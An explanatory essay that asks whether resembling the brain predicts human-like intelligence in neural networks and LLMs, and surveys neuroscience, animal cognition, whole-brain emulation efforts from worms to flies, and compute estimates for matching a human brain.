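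## Is likeness to the brain a reason to expect human-like capability?

Likeness to the brain is good evidence that some neural network could reach human-level intelligence, but weak evidence that any particular network will. Nearly all animals have neurons, but only humans do mathematics. A shared feature is better evidence if it is rare among systems that lack human abilities, or if someone can explain how it produces those abilities.

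### From "some network can" to "this network will"

Supporters of neural networks often treat the brain as an existence proof, a working example which shows that something is possible:

1. People have human-level intelligence.
2. Their brains produce it, and brains are networks of neurons.
3. Artificial units can do whatever neurons contribute to intelligence.
4. So some network of neuron-like units can have human-level intelligence.

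Most researchers accept the third premise, but Roger Penrose would reject it because he thinks the brain does something that no Turing machine can. The premise doesn't require one artificial unit to match one neuron, since many simple units together can do what one complicated neuron does.

The conclusion is about a huge class of networks, though. Suppose each of the brain's 100 trillion connections could have only two strengths. The number of possible settings would be 2 multiplied by itself 100 trillion times, and the argument guarantees only that at least one of them works. To conclude that a particular network will become intelligent, we need two more premises:

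5. The network shares the features of the brain that produce intelligence.
6. Training will find the right weights with the data and computation available.

Listing similarities or differences isn't enough to check premise 5. *Why Brains Beat AI* argues that the brain probably has thousands of ways of processing information that AI lacks, and that it keeps changing its own wiring while an artificial network's design stays fixed. If any of those mechanisms is essential and has no substitute, premise 5 is false for today's networks. But some of the mechanisms may just use chemistry to do what a computer does another way.

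Premise 6 has more support than it used to. *Towards an integration of deep learning and neuroscience* (2016) points out that simple goals, such as making fewer classification errors, can lead networks to develop rich internal representations and powerful abilities. It separately hypothesizes that the brain learns within a structure already suited to its tasks. If so, a network with the brain's learning rule but without its starting structure might learn much less from the same experience.

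### "Science by voodoo doll"

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and its risks, criticized the step from premise 4 to a particular network in two essays from 2008. *Surface Analogies and Deep Causes* (Yudkowsky, 2008) criticizes expecting a program to be intelligent because it is a highly parallel neural network, "just like the human brain". It compares this reasoning to the magical "Law of Similarity", by which people pour water on the ground to make it rain.

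Yudkowsky makes three objections to expecting human-like capability from likeness to the brain. Artificial neurons resemble living ones "the way that a ball bearing resembles a foot". Earthworms have neurons too. Most importantly, two things that share one property need not share another, so copying one surface feature of the brain gives no reason to expect the rest. He calls that expectation "science by voodoo doll". He makes an exception for a network as similar to human brains as they are to each other, which in practice would mean a whole-brain emulation.

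He asks instead how a system works inside. A computer chip can add because its designers understood addition well enough to prove that the transistors would do it. The beads of solder on a circuit board look a little like the beads on an abacus, but the resemblance doesn't help the chip add, and it would work equally well if nobody had ever made an abacus. He challenges the builder of a neural network to explain, without mentioning the brain, how the algorithm will produce intelligence.

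*Failure By Analogy* (Yudkowsky, 2008) suggests that neurons may not be the important fact about brains. Evolution had no way to invent transistors, so it built everything from cells, and the brain's abilities may come from the long selection that shaped it rather than from the material. Yudkowsky also imagines someone who counts the signals passing between neurons each second, buys a supercomputer that does as many operations per second, and waits for intelligence to emerge. This person can cite only the brain as a reason to think that much computation is enough.

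Yudkowsky admits that analogies sometimes work, as when someone who once crossed a river on a fallen log crosses it again by pushing another log across. He thinks they get less reliable as the things compared become more complex and less alike. One commenter on *Failure By Analogy* asked whether this just means "prefer better analogies", and another called analogies great generators of guesses. Both points fit most of what he wrote. An engineer can get an idea from the brain and then test it, as LeCun and colleagues did with convolution.

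### Did the success of neural networks prove him wrong?

In *Surface Analogies and Deep Causes*, Yudkowsky wrote that building a neural network and expecting it to think was no better than building a computer in the shape of a little person and hoping it would walk. A later commenter quoted the passage and said it had "aged poorly". Anyone who took the passage as a forecast would have badly underestimated neural networks.

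An LLM has the same units and wiring before training as after it, but before training it produces gibberish. If its developers trained it only on chess games, it might play chess well and do nothing else. Its likeness to the brain in units and wiring is the same in all these cases, so that likeness can't explain why only one of them can hold a conversation. The difference comes from the training, and people had neural networks for decades before they had the data, computers and methods to train them this well.

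Yudkowsky also wrote that nobody would succeed in designing AI without being able to explain how the algorithm would produce intelligence. This claim has held up less well. LLM developers can explain how training lowers the error in predicting text, but they couldn't have derived from this that a model would learn to write programs. They found out by building larger models and testing them. Unless by "AI" he meant something much more advanced than today's systems, engineers have made a great deal of progress without the understanding he thought they needed.

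The success of neural networks therefore shows that some people reached a correct conclusion from a weak argument. The brain analogy still deserves some credit as a guide to research, because it encouraged a few scientists to keep working on networks when most of the field had given up on them. But this is only one success, and networks with more brain-like features, such as spikes, have not overtaken ordinary networks.

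### Cannell's universal learner

The engineer Jacob Cannell tries to give the causal explanation Yudkowsky asked for. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* (Cannell, 2015) contrasts two theories of the brain. According to evolved modularity, the mind is a collection of specialised programs that evolved for tasks such as recognising faces or avoiding predators. According to the universal learning hypothesis, which Cannell supports, people learn almost all their important mental abilities, starting from an inherited learning mechanism, a system of rewards, a rough initial layout and a small set of simple circuits.

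His main evidence comes from brains that receive unusual input. In 2000 Jitendra Sharma and colleagues reported that they had rerouted signals from young ferrets' eyes to the auditory cortex, which normally handles sound. It developed cells that respond to lines at particular angles, as the visual cortex does, and the ferrets could see with it, though less well than normal. Some blind people who find their way by listening to echoes process the echoes partly in the area that normally handles vision.

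If one learning method can produce both sight and hearing, a network that uses the same method could learn other human abilities from the right data. Cannell thought the rapid success of deep learning supported this. He expected human-level AI around when engineers could train networks roughly the size of the brain. In 2015 one graphics processor (GPU) could run about 10 million artificial neurons with 10 billion connections. The brain has about 10,000 times as many of each, so his estimate implied about 10,000 GPUs, which a large organisation could afford.

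One commenter objected that the same brain regions do the same jobs in different people and even in different species, and that damage to one region can remove a specific ability, such as recognising faces. Cannell reasonably replied that damage to a computer also destroys whatever software was stored in the damaged part, so losing a specific ability doesn't show that it was innate. But the ferret experiment shows only that one area of cortex can do another's job. It doesn't show that backpropagation in an artificial network is the same kind of learning, which the argument also depends on.

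The commenter also warned that whenever an AI technique becomes popular, some people claim the brain works that way, until the next technique arrives. Still, Cannell's forecast has held up better than most from 2015. He has since pointed out that AI began to match people at many tasks once its training used about as much computation as a human brain does while growing up. The two amounts match only loosely, though. By one rough estimate, a person's brain performs the equivalent of 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime, while Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took 2 × 10²⁵. That is nearly 70 times as much, yet GPT-4 was still far less capable than a person at many tasks. Estimates for the brain also vary so widely that almost any date in the past decade could fit one of them.

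### Byrnes: copy the algorithm, not the cells

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, agrees with Cannell about much of the neuroscience but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about LLMs. In a 2025 essay, he describes the human cortex as a more or less uniform learning algorithm that starts out random, with about 100 million repeating units of roughly six layers each. He thinks this algorithm is the main source of human intelligence and that nobody yet knows how it works, but he expects someone to discover it and use it to build human-level AI.

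Byrnes doesn't think engineers need to copy neurons in detail. The circuit that controls a crab's stomach, for example, is so complicated that researchers still struggle to explain it, but its function is to produce a rhythm, which a programmer can do in one line of code. He argues that the useful part of what any brain circuit does should likewise be simple enough to understand and rewrite. So the likeness that matters to him is in the learning algorithm, and he treats spikes and cell chemistry as details of how biology runs it.

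By that standard, LLMs are different. Byrnes says they get their power almost entirely from imitating human text, which makes them capable quickly but ties them to what people already know. Human groups invented farming, science and rockets without anyone to imitate. He also cites the deaf children in Nicaragua who had no sign language to learn and created one with its own grammar. He predicts that LLMs will never be able to found a company and grow it to a billion dollars in yearly revenue without human help, even with more reinforcement learning and better tools.

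In *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, Byrnes (2026) contrasts a person, whose brain changes over a year of studying a subject, with a model whose weights are frozen. The model would have to imitate the results of that whole process in its activations, however much text it could take in at once. Byrnes accepts that engineers might write software that keeps retraining an LLM, but argues that the continual learning would then come from that software and not from imitation.

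Byrnes doesn't claim that LLMs will stop improving. In June 2026 he said he regretted using the word "plateau", and compared LLMs to chess programs, which get stronger every year without learning to do anything else. He expects the new kind of AI in perhaps 5 to 25 years and thinks it might need only about as much hardware as one gaming computer. He regards it as a serious danger rather than a goal.

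Byrnes's critics reply that he infers a simple algorithm from the brain, which is messier than an LLM. Byrnes answers that the brain's design has to fit in the genome, but this only sets an upper limit on its complexity, and six billion bits can describe a very complex design. Critics also point out that several quite different network designs perform about as well as transformers, which suggests that scale matters more than the algorithm. That comparison covers only designs already tried, so it can't rule out a better one. Byrnes's forecast about companies is easier to test, and nobody has yet shown an LLM doing what he says it can't.

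Cannell and Byrnes fill in premise 5 differently. Both think the cortex is a general learner, but Cannell thinks artificial networks already share what makes it general, while Byrnes thinks they don't. Experiments on rewired ferrets can't settle this disagreement, because they are evidence about the cortex, not about LLMs.

### What animal brains show

Animals are a better test of whether resembling the human brain leads to human-like ability, because many animals' brains are far more like ours than any artificial network is. A chimpanzee's brain has the same main parts as ours, nearly all the same cell types, and a six-layered neocortex. Its neurons almost certainly follow the same learning rule as ours, whatever that rule is. Yet chimpanzees raised in human homes learned only a limited number of words or signs and never mastered grammar.

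The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel made it much easier to compare brains by number of neurons. Her method dissolves brain tissue into an even soup of cell nuclei. Each cell has one nucleus, so researchers can stain the ones from neurons, count them in a small sample and multiply. The table gives results from her and her colleagues, in billions of neurons:

| Species | Cerebral cortex | Rest of the brain | Total |
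|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 16 | 70 | 86 |
| Chimpanzee (estimated from brain size) | About 6 | About 22 | About 28 |
| African elephant | 5.6 | 251 | 257 |
| Raven | 1.2 (pallium) | 1.0 | 2.2 |

The elephant has three times as many neurons as a person, so the total number can't explain why people are unusual. Nearly 98% of the elephant's neurons are in the cerebellum, which helps control movement and may be needed more in an animal with a trunk. The elephant's cortex weighs about twice as much as ours but has about a third as many neurons. These elephant figures come from a single animal.

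Herculano-Houzel concludes that people owe their abilities largely to the number of neurons in the cortex, which is higher in people than in anything else in the table. Long-finned pilot whales may be an exception. In 2014 Heidi Mortensen and colleagues estimated that these whales have about 37 billion neurons in the neocortex, more than twice as many as people. But Mortensen's team used a different counting method, and Herculano-Houzel's rules for how brains scale predict a far lower number. If the higher count is right, having many cortical neurons isn't enough to produce human-like abilities.

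Crows and ravens show that a layered neocortex isn't necessary for at least some kinds of reasoning. Birds instead have a pallium that shares an evolutionary origin with the neocortex, but most of its neurons form clusters rather than six layers. New Caledonian crows can drop stones into a tube of water to bring floating food within reach, and they prefer stones to objects that float. In 2020 Simone Pika and colleagues gave eight young ravens a set of tests that others had used with apes, and the ravens did about as well as chimpanzees and orangutans on most of them.

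The resemblance may be closer at the level of circuits. Martin Stacho and colleagues found in the same year that nerve fibres in the pallium of pigeons and owls form a grid of columns and layers similar to the mammalian cortex. This fits Byrnes's view that different tissue can run similar algorithms. Anatomists had looked at bird brains for more than a century and mostly seen the differences, which shows how hard it is to judge likeness before knowing which features matter.

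### Scale, development or culture?

The difference in intelligence between people and chimpanzees could come from scale. People have nearly three times as many cortical neurons, in a brain that otherwise follows the usual primate plan. The two lineages separated only six or seven million years ago, which left little time for a completely new way of learning to evolve. But a threefold increase is small compared with the growth of artificial neural networks, which developers have made thousands of times larger. For scale to explain the difference, a threefold increase would have to have a very large effect in that particular size range.

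Development may help explain why a modest difference had such large effects. In 2012 Xiling Liu and colleagues studied genes involved in building connections between neurons in the prefrontal cortex, an area important for planning. The genes' activity peaked within the first year in chimpanzees and macaques, but as late as age five in people. A human child's brain therefore keeps developing for longer, while the child is learning to talk and being taught by adults.

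Esther Herrmann and colleagues found good evidence for the importance of learning from others in 2007. They gave the same tests to 105 children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans:

| Group | Space, quantity and cause | Learning from and understanding others |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 68% | 74% |
| Chimpanzees | 68% | 36% |
| Orangutans | 59% | 33% |

The children had more cortical neurons than the chimpanzees but did no better at the physical problems. The children were young and the chimpanzees were mostly older, so the extra neurons may still make a difference. But the result suggests that people outperform chimpanzees partly because they learn so well from each other. *Why Brains Beat AI* also lists social learning among the brain's advantages.

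History supports this explanation too. Our species is about 300,000 years old, and farming began only about 12,000 years ago, so people with brains much like ours lived without it for about 96% of that time. Byrnes is right that one brain design eventually produced rockets, but it needed thousands of generations of accumulated knowledge. The chimpanzees in human homes show that culture isn't enough without a brain that can absorb it.

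LLMs are much less like a human brain than a chimpanzee's brain is, but they learn from an enormous written record of human culture, and they can write essays and programs, which no chimpanzee can. For language and mathematics at least, likeness to the human brain is a poor guide to which system will be more capable.

### How much should a shared feature count?

A commenter on *Surface Analogies and Deep Causes* argued that if two things share one property, the simplest hypothesis is that they share the rest. Another replied that this claim was far too strong. The first then conceded that two things probably do differ, because there are so many ways they could. Probability theory lets us calculate how much evidence one shared feature provides for others.

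Imagine 1,000 proposed AI designs, of which 100 would reach human-level intelligence. Before learning anything about a design, we should give it a 10% chance. Now suppose that we learn it has a feature in common with the brain, and that all 100 successful designs have this feature. The new probability depends on how many of the 900 unsuccessful designs have it as well:

| Share of unsuccessful designs with the feature | Number of them | Chance that a design with the feature succeeds |
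|---|---|---|
| 90% | 810 | 100/910 = 11% |
| 20% | 180 | 100/280 = 36% |
| 2% | 18 | 100/118 = 85% |

These numbers are invented, but "consists of many simple connected units" clearly belongs near the first row. The brains of earthworms and chimpanzees fit that description, as do thousands of failed networks, so learning that a design fits it should barely change our minds. If anyone could show that a network had a learning algorithm that works as well as the human cortex on any kind of input, that feature would belong much further down the table.

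The example also assumes that every successful design has the feature. We can't be sure of that, because we know of only one kind of system that everyone agrees has human-level intelligence. If only 80 of the 100 successful designs had the feature, along with 810 of the others, the chance that a design with the feature succeeds would be 80/890, or 9%. Likeness to the brain would then be slight evidence against success.

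Several similarities to the brain aren't necessarily stronger evidence than one. Suppose 100 of 1,000 designs succeed, and three brain-like features are each found in all the successful designs and 20% of the others. A design known to have one of these features has a 36% chance of success. If the features occur independently among the unsuccessful designs, only about 7 of those 900 have all three, so a design with all three has a 93% chance. But if the features always come together, as units, links and adjustable weights do in neural networks, the chance stays at 36%.

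How strongly a network of neurons indicates intelligence also depends on the comparison group. It is excellent evidence among all physical objects, including rocks, but almost no evidence among animals and serious AI designs, because nearly all of them have something like one. Yudkowsky complained about people who choose the comparison that suits their argument.

If a network has already solved a wide range of new problems, knowing that it has neuron-like units adds little evidence about whether it can solve others of that kind. Likeness to the brain is more useful for predicting untested abilities, such as continuing to learn a job for years, but only if the shared feature helps people do it.

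## Would a working copy of a human brain be as intelligent as a person?

If the brain is a physical mechanism, a detailed enough working copy of a human brain should be as intelligent as the person it came from. But nobody knows how much detail is enough, and nobody has copied any animal's brain well enough to reproduce everything the animal does. Researchers have had the wiring diagram of a worm with 302 neurons since 1986, and they still can't simulate all of its behaviour.

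### How to copy a brain

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, describe whole-brain emulation as a sequence of steps:

1. Researchers record the activity of as many neurons as they can while the animal is alive and behaving.
2. After its death, they preserve the brain chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph the slices with an electron microscope.
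3. Software traces each neuron from slice to slice and finds the synapses, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome.
4. Researchers infer how each cell and synapse behaves from its shape, its molecules and the recordings.
5. A computer simulates all the cells together, and the researchers connect the simulation to a virtual or robotic body.

An emulation has to produce the right behaviour for the same reasons as the original brain. Zanichelli and colleagues contrast this with an LLM trained on someone's diary. The LLM might imitate the writer's style and opinions, but it would probably make something up if asked about a childhood event the diary doesn't mention. An emulation of the writer's brain would either remember the event or report that it couldn't.

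One argument that a copy would be as able as the original starts with a single neuron. Suppose a tiny device replaced one of your neurons and always sent the signals that the neuron would have sent. The cells around it would carry on as before, and so would you. If similar devices replaced every other cell that sends signals in your brain, your muscles would still receive the same commands, so you would give the same answers and solve the same problems. A computer that calculated all those signals could do this too, if it had a body to control. Real neurons are noisy, so the copy's choices would sometimes differ from yours, just as your own choices could differ if you faced the same situation again.

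In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) uses the same idea to simplify the problem. He argues that a process inside a cell affects what a person can do only if it changes the signals the cell sends to other cells. This argument is compatible with Searle's view because it is only about performance, but it is incompatible with Penrose's.

People who accept the argument still disagree about how much detail the copy needs. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and found that their answers depended heavily on where they placed the burden of proof. Some start with simple models that have had some success and want evidence before adding detail, while others assume that the brain's chemistry matters until someone shows that a simplification works. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom informally polled attendees at a brain emulation workshop for their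 2008 report. Most expected the necessary detail to fall between a network of spiking neurons and a model of the chemicals inside each cell. That range is very wide, and people who attend such workshops are probably more optimistic than most neuroscientists.

### The worm

In 1986, John White and colleagues published the connectome of *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long. They traced its neurons by hand through printed micrographs of several worms and mapped roughly 5,000 chemical synapses. Later maps showed that 40% to 50% of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age. All these worms show typical worm behaviour, so the exact connections can't all be essential.

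BAAIWorm, one of the most complete simulations, was released in 2024 and models 136 of the worm's neurons in detail, connected to a virtual body with 96 muscles. The simulated worm wriggles in a realistic zigzag towards an attractive chemical, but it can't do most of what a real worm does, such as learning to avoid a smell. Its builders had electrical recordings to check only five of the model neurons, and they adjusted the synapses until the network's activity looked right. In or before 2020, Stephen Larson of OpenWorm, an earlier project, told Carlsmith that no model captured even half of the worm's behaviour, and BAAIWorm still doesn't reproduce most of it.

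### The fruit fly

In 2024 the FlyWire project published the connectome of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 139,000 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. Proofreading it took 33 person-years. Two models from the same year show how much researchers can learn from fly wiring.

Janne Lappalainen and colleagues modelled about 45,000 neurons in the fly's visual system. They took the connections from electron microscope images, but didn't know the strength of each type of synapse or how quickly each type of cell responded. To find these values, they trained the model to detect motion in clips from an animated film. The trained model reproduced known properties of the real cells, including which types respond to movement in a particular direction. It did much worse when they changed the wiring or swapped excitatory and inhibitory synapses. So by combining the wiring with the task, they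 learned much that they couldn't have learned from either alone.

Philip Shiu and colleagues modelled nearly the whole fly brain, with more than 127,000 simple spiking neurons. They fitted only one number, which set the strength of every synapse. They chose it so that strong activity in the sugar sensors would make a neuron that extends the fly's mouthpart fire at about 80% of its maximum rate. They then activated or silenced other neurons in the model and compared the results with experiments on real flies. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, one of whom is Shiu, 91% of 164 predictions were correct.

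That is a remarkable result for a model with one adjustable number. But the predictions were mainly about feeding and grooming, which depend on well-studied circuits. The model also has no body, and its neurons, unlike a living fly's, are silent until something stimulates them.

### Did a company upload a fly?

In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems released a video of a simulated fly moving, and its chief executive, Michael Andregg, announced that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that Eon had connected a model of more than 125,000 neurons to a virtual body and produced several behaviours. Futurism identifies the body as NeuroMechFly v2, which Swiss researchers had already built. Futurism also reports that the brain model predicted the simulated fly's movements with 95% accuracy, but this appears to garble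 Shiu's results, which came from a model without a body.

Eon released no scientific paper with the video. According to *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, it later published a blog post explaining how it had combined existing models. The biggest missing piece was the connection between brain and body. In Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*, Andregg concedes that Eon couldn't trace the motor neurons, because nobody had scanned the fly's body. So something other than the fly's own wiring had to turn the brain model's output into leg movements. Kenneth Hayworth, who advises Eon, says he had told the company not to claim an upload without very good evidence.

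*The digital sphinx* shows why a video of a walking fly is poor evidence. It connected a model of the worm's nervous system to a virtual fly body through trainable artificial networks, then used reinforcement learning to make the body copy the movements of real flies. The virtual fly walked, even though worms have no legs.

The experiment doesn't prove that the worm's wiring contributed nothing. Reviewers for the journal eLife pointed out that worms also move rhythmically, so their circuits might have supplied a useful rhythm. They asked for the test to be repeated with shuffled or random wiring. Eon's system may also have worked differently, and the experiment couldn't reproduce it without a paper or code. But a body that walks well doesn't show that the brain model inside it is accurate.

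A better test would be to silence particular neurons in the model and in living flies, and see whether the same behaviours disappear. Researchers could also look in the model for known patterns of brain activity, such as the spot that tracks which way the fly is facing. Carboncopies, a group that promotes brain emulation, responded to the episode by calling for agreed definitions and validation standards.

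### Mice and people

The largest detailed map of a mouse's brain, which the MICrONS consortium published in 2025, covers one cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2% of the brain. It contains about 120,000 neurons, slightly fewer than a fly's brain, but 523 million synapses, about ten times as many. People have proofread only a small fraction of the neurons. The consortium had recorded the activity of many of the same cells while the mouse watched videos, which makes the map especially useful for studying how wiring relates to activity.

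Cost is now the main obstacle to mapping a whole mouse brain. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate of $200 million to $300 million for imaging and $7 billion to $21 billion for proofreading. Newer software makes far fewer errors, and Zanichelli and colleagues think it has reduced the cost of proofreading to about that of imaging.

A human brain would be much harder to map. Researchers imaged one cubic millimetre of human cortex, less than a millionth of the brain, but had fully proofread the reconstructions of only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. Recent work on young zebrafish cost about $100 per neuron. At that price, a human brain's 86 billion neurons would cost $8.6 trillion. The images alone would fill more than two billion one-terabyte drives.

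### Why a wiring diagram isn't enough

The same wiring can do different things if the synapses have different strengths. Suppose a neuron fires when its total input reaches 1, and two other neurons each connect to it through five synapses. If each synapse adds 0.12, one active neuron contributes 0.6, so the cell fires only when both are active. If each synapse adds 0.25, one active neuron contributes 1.25, which is enough to make the cell fire. A diagram that shows only the connections would be identical in both cases.

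Electron microscope images give clues to a synapse's strength, such as its size, but they show very little of the chemistry. They mostly don't show which receptors a synapse has or which ion channels control how a cell responds. They can also miss gap junctions, which are direct electrical links between cells. In an experiment described by Zanichelli and colleagues, Francesco Randi and colleagues activated neurons in the worm's head one at a time and measured how others responded. Across more than 23,000 pairs of neurons, signals often didn't travel as the wiring diagram predicted, partly because neurons also release chemicals that act on cells they don't touch.

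Recording more activity would help, but no method can yet record more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. The most recorded at once in a mouse is about a million neurons, or 1% to 2% of its brain. Zanichelli and colleagues doubt that recordings will cover a whole mammalian brain in the foreseeable future. They propose learning how structure relates to activity in worms, flies and fish, and then using that knowledge to fill in what researchers can't measure in mammals. This will work only if the same relationships hold in much larger brains.

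A copy of a human brain would also have to include what the person has learned. Much of that probably lies in the strengths of particular synapses, so a model built from average human wiring would need something like a childhood before it could hold a conversation. Even a perfect scan captures only one moment, so the copy would also need the rules by which the brain's connections change in order to keep learning. Without them, it might answer questions from old memories but form no new ones, much like an LLM with frozen weights.

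### How much computation would it take?

Carlsmith considers four ways to estimate the computation needed to match a human brain:

- The mechanistic method adds up the operations needed to model the signals between cells.
- The functional method takes a part of the brain whose job software can already approximate, then scales up. Hans Moravec started with the retina in this way and arrived at 10¹⁴ calculations per second for the whole brain.
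- The limit method uses physics. Erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, so a brain running on 20 watts can erase at most about 10²² bits per second.
- The communication method starts from how much information the brain can move around. Carlsmith discusses it only briefly.

He gives most weight to the mechanistic method. For signals passing through synapses, the calculation is:

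| | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses in the brain | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁵ |
| Spikes reaching each synapse per second | 0.1 | 1 |
| Operations needed per spike | 1 | 100 |
| **Total operations per second** | **10¹³** | **10¹⁷** |

The low estimate assumes that a spike adds the synapse's weight to the receiving cell's total, which takes one operation. The high estimate allows for effects that build up and fade over time. Both assume that a synapse needs no computation when no spike arrives. A simulation that updated every synapse each millisecond would need 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ updates per second.

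The model also has to calculate when each neuron fires. A very simple neuron model takes 5,000 to 13,000 operations per second, or about 10¹⁵ for 100 billion neurons. A classic model that tracks the flow of ions takes 1.2 million per neuron, or about 10¹⁷ in total. Imitating every neuron with a deep network, as Beniaguev's team did with one simulated cell, could take 10¹⁸ or more. Carlsmith finds 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second plausible overall. He thinks 10¹⁵ is more likely than not to be enough with the right software, and gives less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ is needed.

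Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra, a current AI chip, can perform roughly 5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second at 8-bit precision, which Carlsmith guesses would be adequate. The table compares this peak speed with his estimates and with some of Sandberg and Bostrom's:

| Estimate | Operations per second | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith's best guess | 10¹⁵ | 1 |
| Top of Carlsmith's range | 10¹⁷ | 20 |
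| Network of spiking neurons | 10¹⁸ | 200 |
| Chemicals inside each cell | 10²⁵ | 2 billion |
| Behaviour of single molecules | 10⁴³ | 2 × 10²⁷ |

Real simulations run well below peak speed, and memory is a tighter limit. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a simulated mouse neuron takes up 15 to 30 kilobytes. If human neurons needed the same, simulating a human brain would take 1.3 to 2.6 million gigabytes. At 288 gigabytes per chip, that would require about 4,500 to 9,000 chips, which would have to exchange signals very quickly. AI companies already run data centres with many more chips than that.

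Hardware is probably not the main obstacle unless the copy has to include the chemistry inside cells. An ordinary computer can easily simulate the worm's 302 neurons, but researchers still don't know what to put in the simulation. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* calls a human emulation "a matter of when, not if", but puts it a few decades away. One of the institute's scientists co-wrote the *State of Brain Emulation Report*, so the forecast comes from inside a small and hopeful field.

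### Neurons that played Pong

Some researchers have used living neurons instead of simulating them. In 2022 Brett Kagan and colleagues at the Australian company Cortical Labs grew about 800,000 human or mouse neurons on a chip and connected them to a simple version of the video game Pong. Electrodes stimulated one region to indicate where the ball was, and activity in other regions moved the paddle. The neurons received a brief, predictable signal after a hit and several seconds of random stimulation after a miss. The experiment drew on Karl Friston's theory that nervous systems act to make their inputs more predictable.

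The cultures' rallies got longer within a 20-minute session, and cultures that received no feedback didn't show the same improvement. But the rallies remained short, and the cultures seemed to have to learn again in each new session.

Kagan's team said that the neurons exhibited sentience, meaning that they responded to sensory input through adaptive internal processes. Fuat Balcı and colleagues objected in 2023 that the results didn't justify calling the neurons sentient or intelligent. A year later, Vincent Strong and colleagues connected a similar game to a slab of gel with no cells in it. The gel's play also improved somewhat, because earlier stimulation changed how ions were spread through it. Getting slightly better at Pong therefore isn't good evidence of intelligence, even when real neurons are playing.

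Kagan's cultures had more than five times as many neurons as a fruit fly's brain. A fly can walk, fly, find food, court a mate and remember being rejected, but nobody has shown a dish of neurons doing anything nearly as varied.
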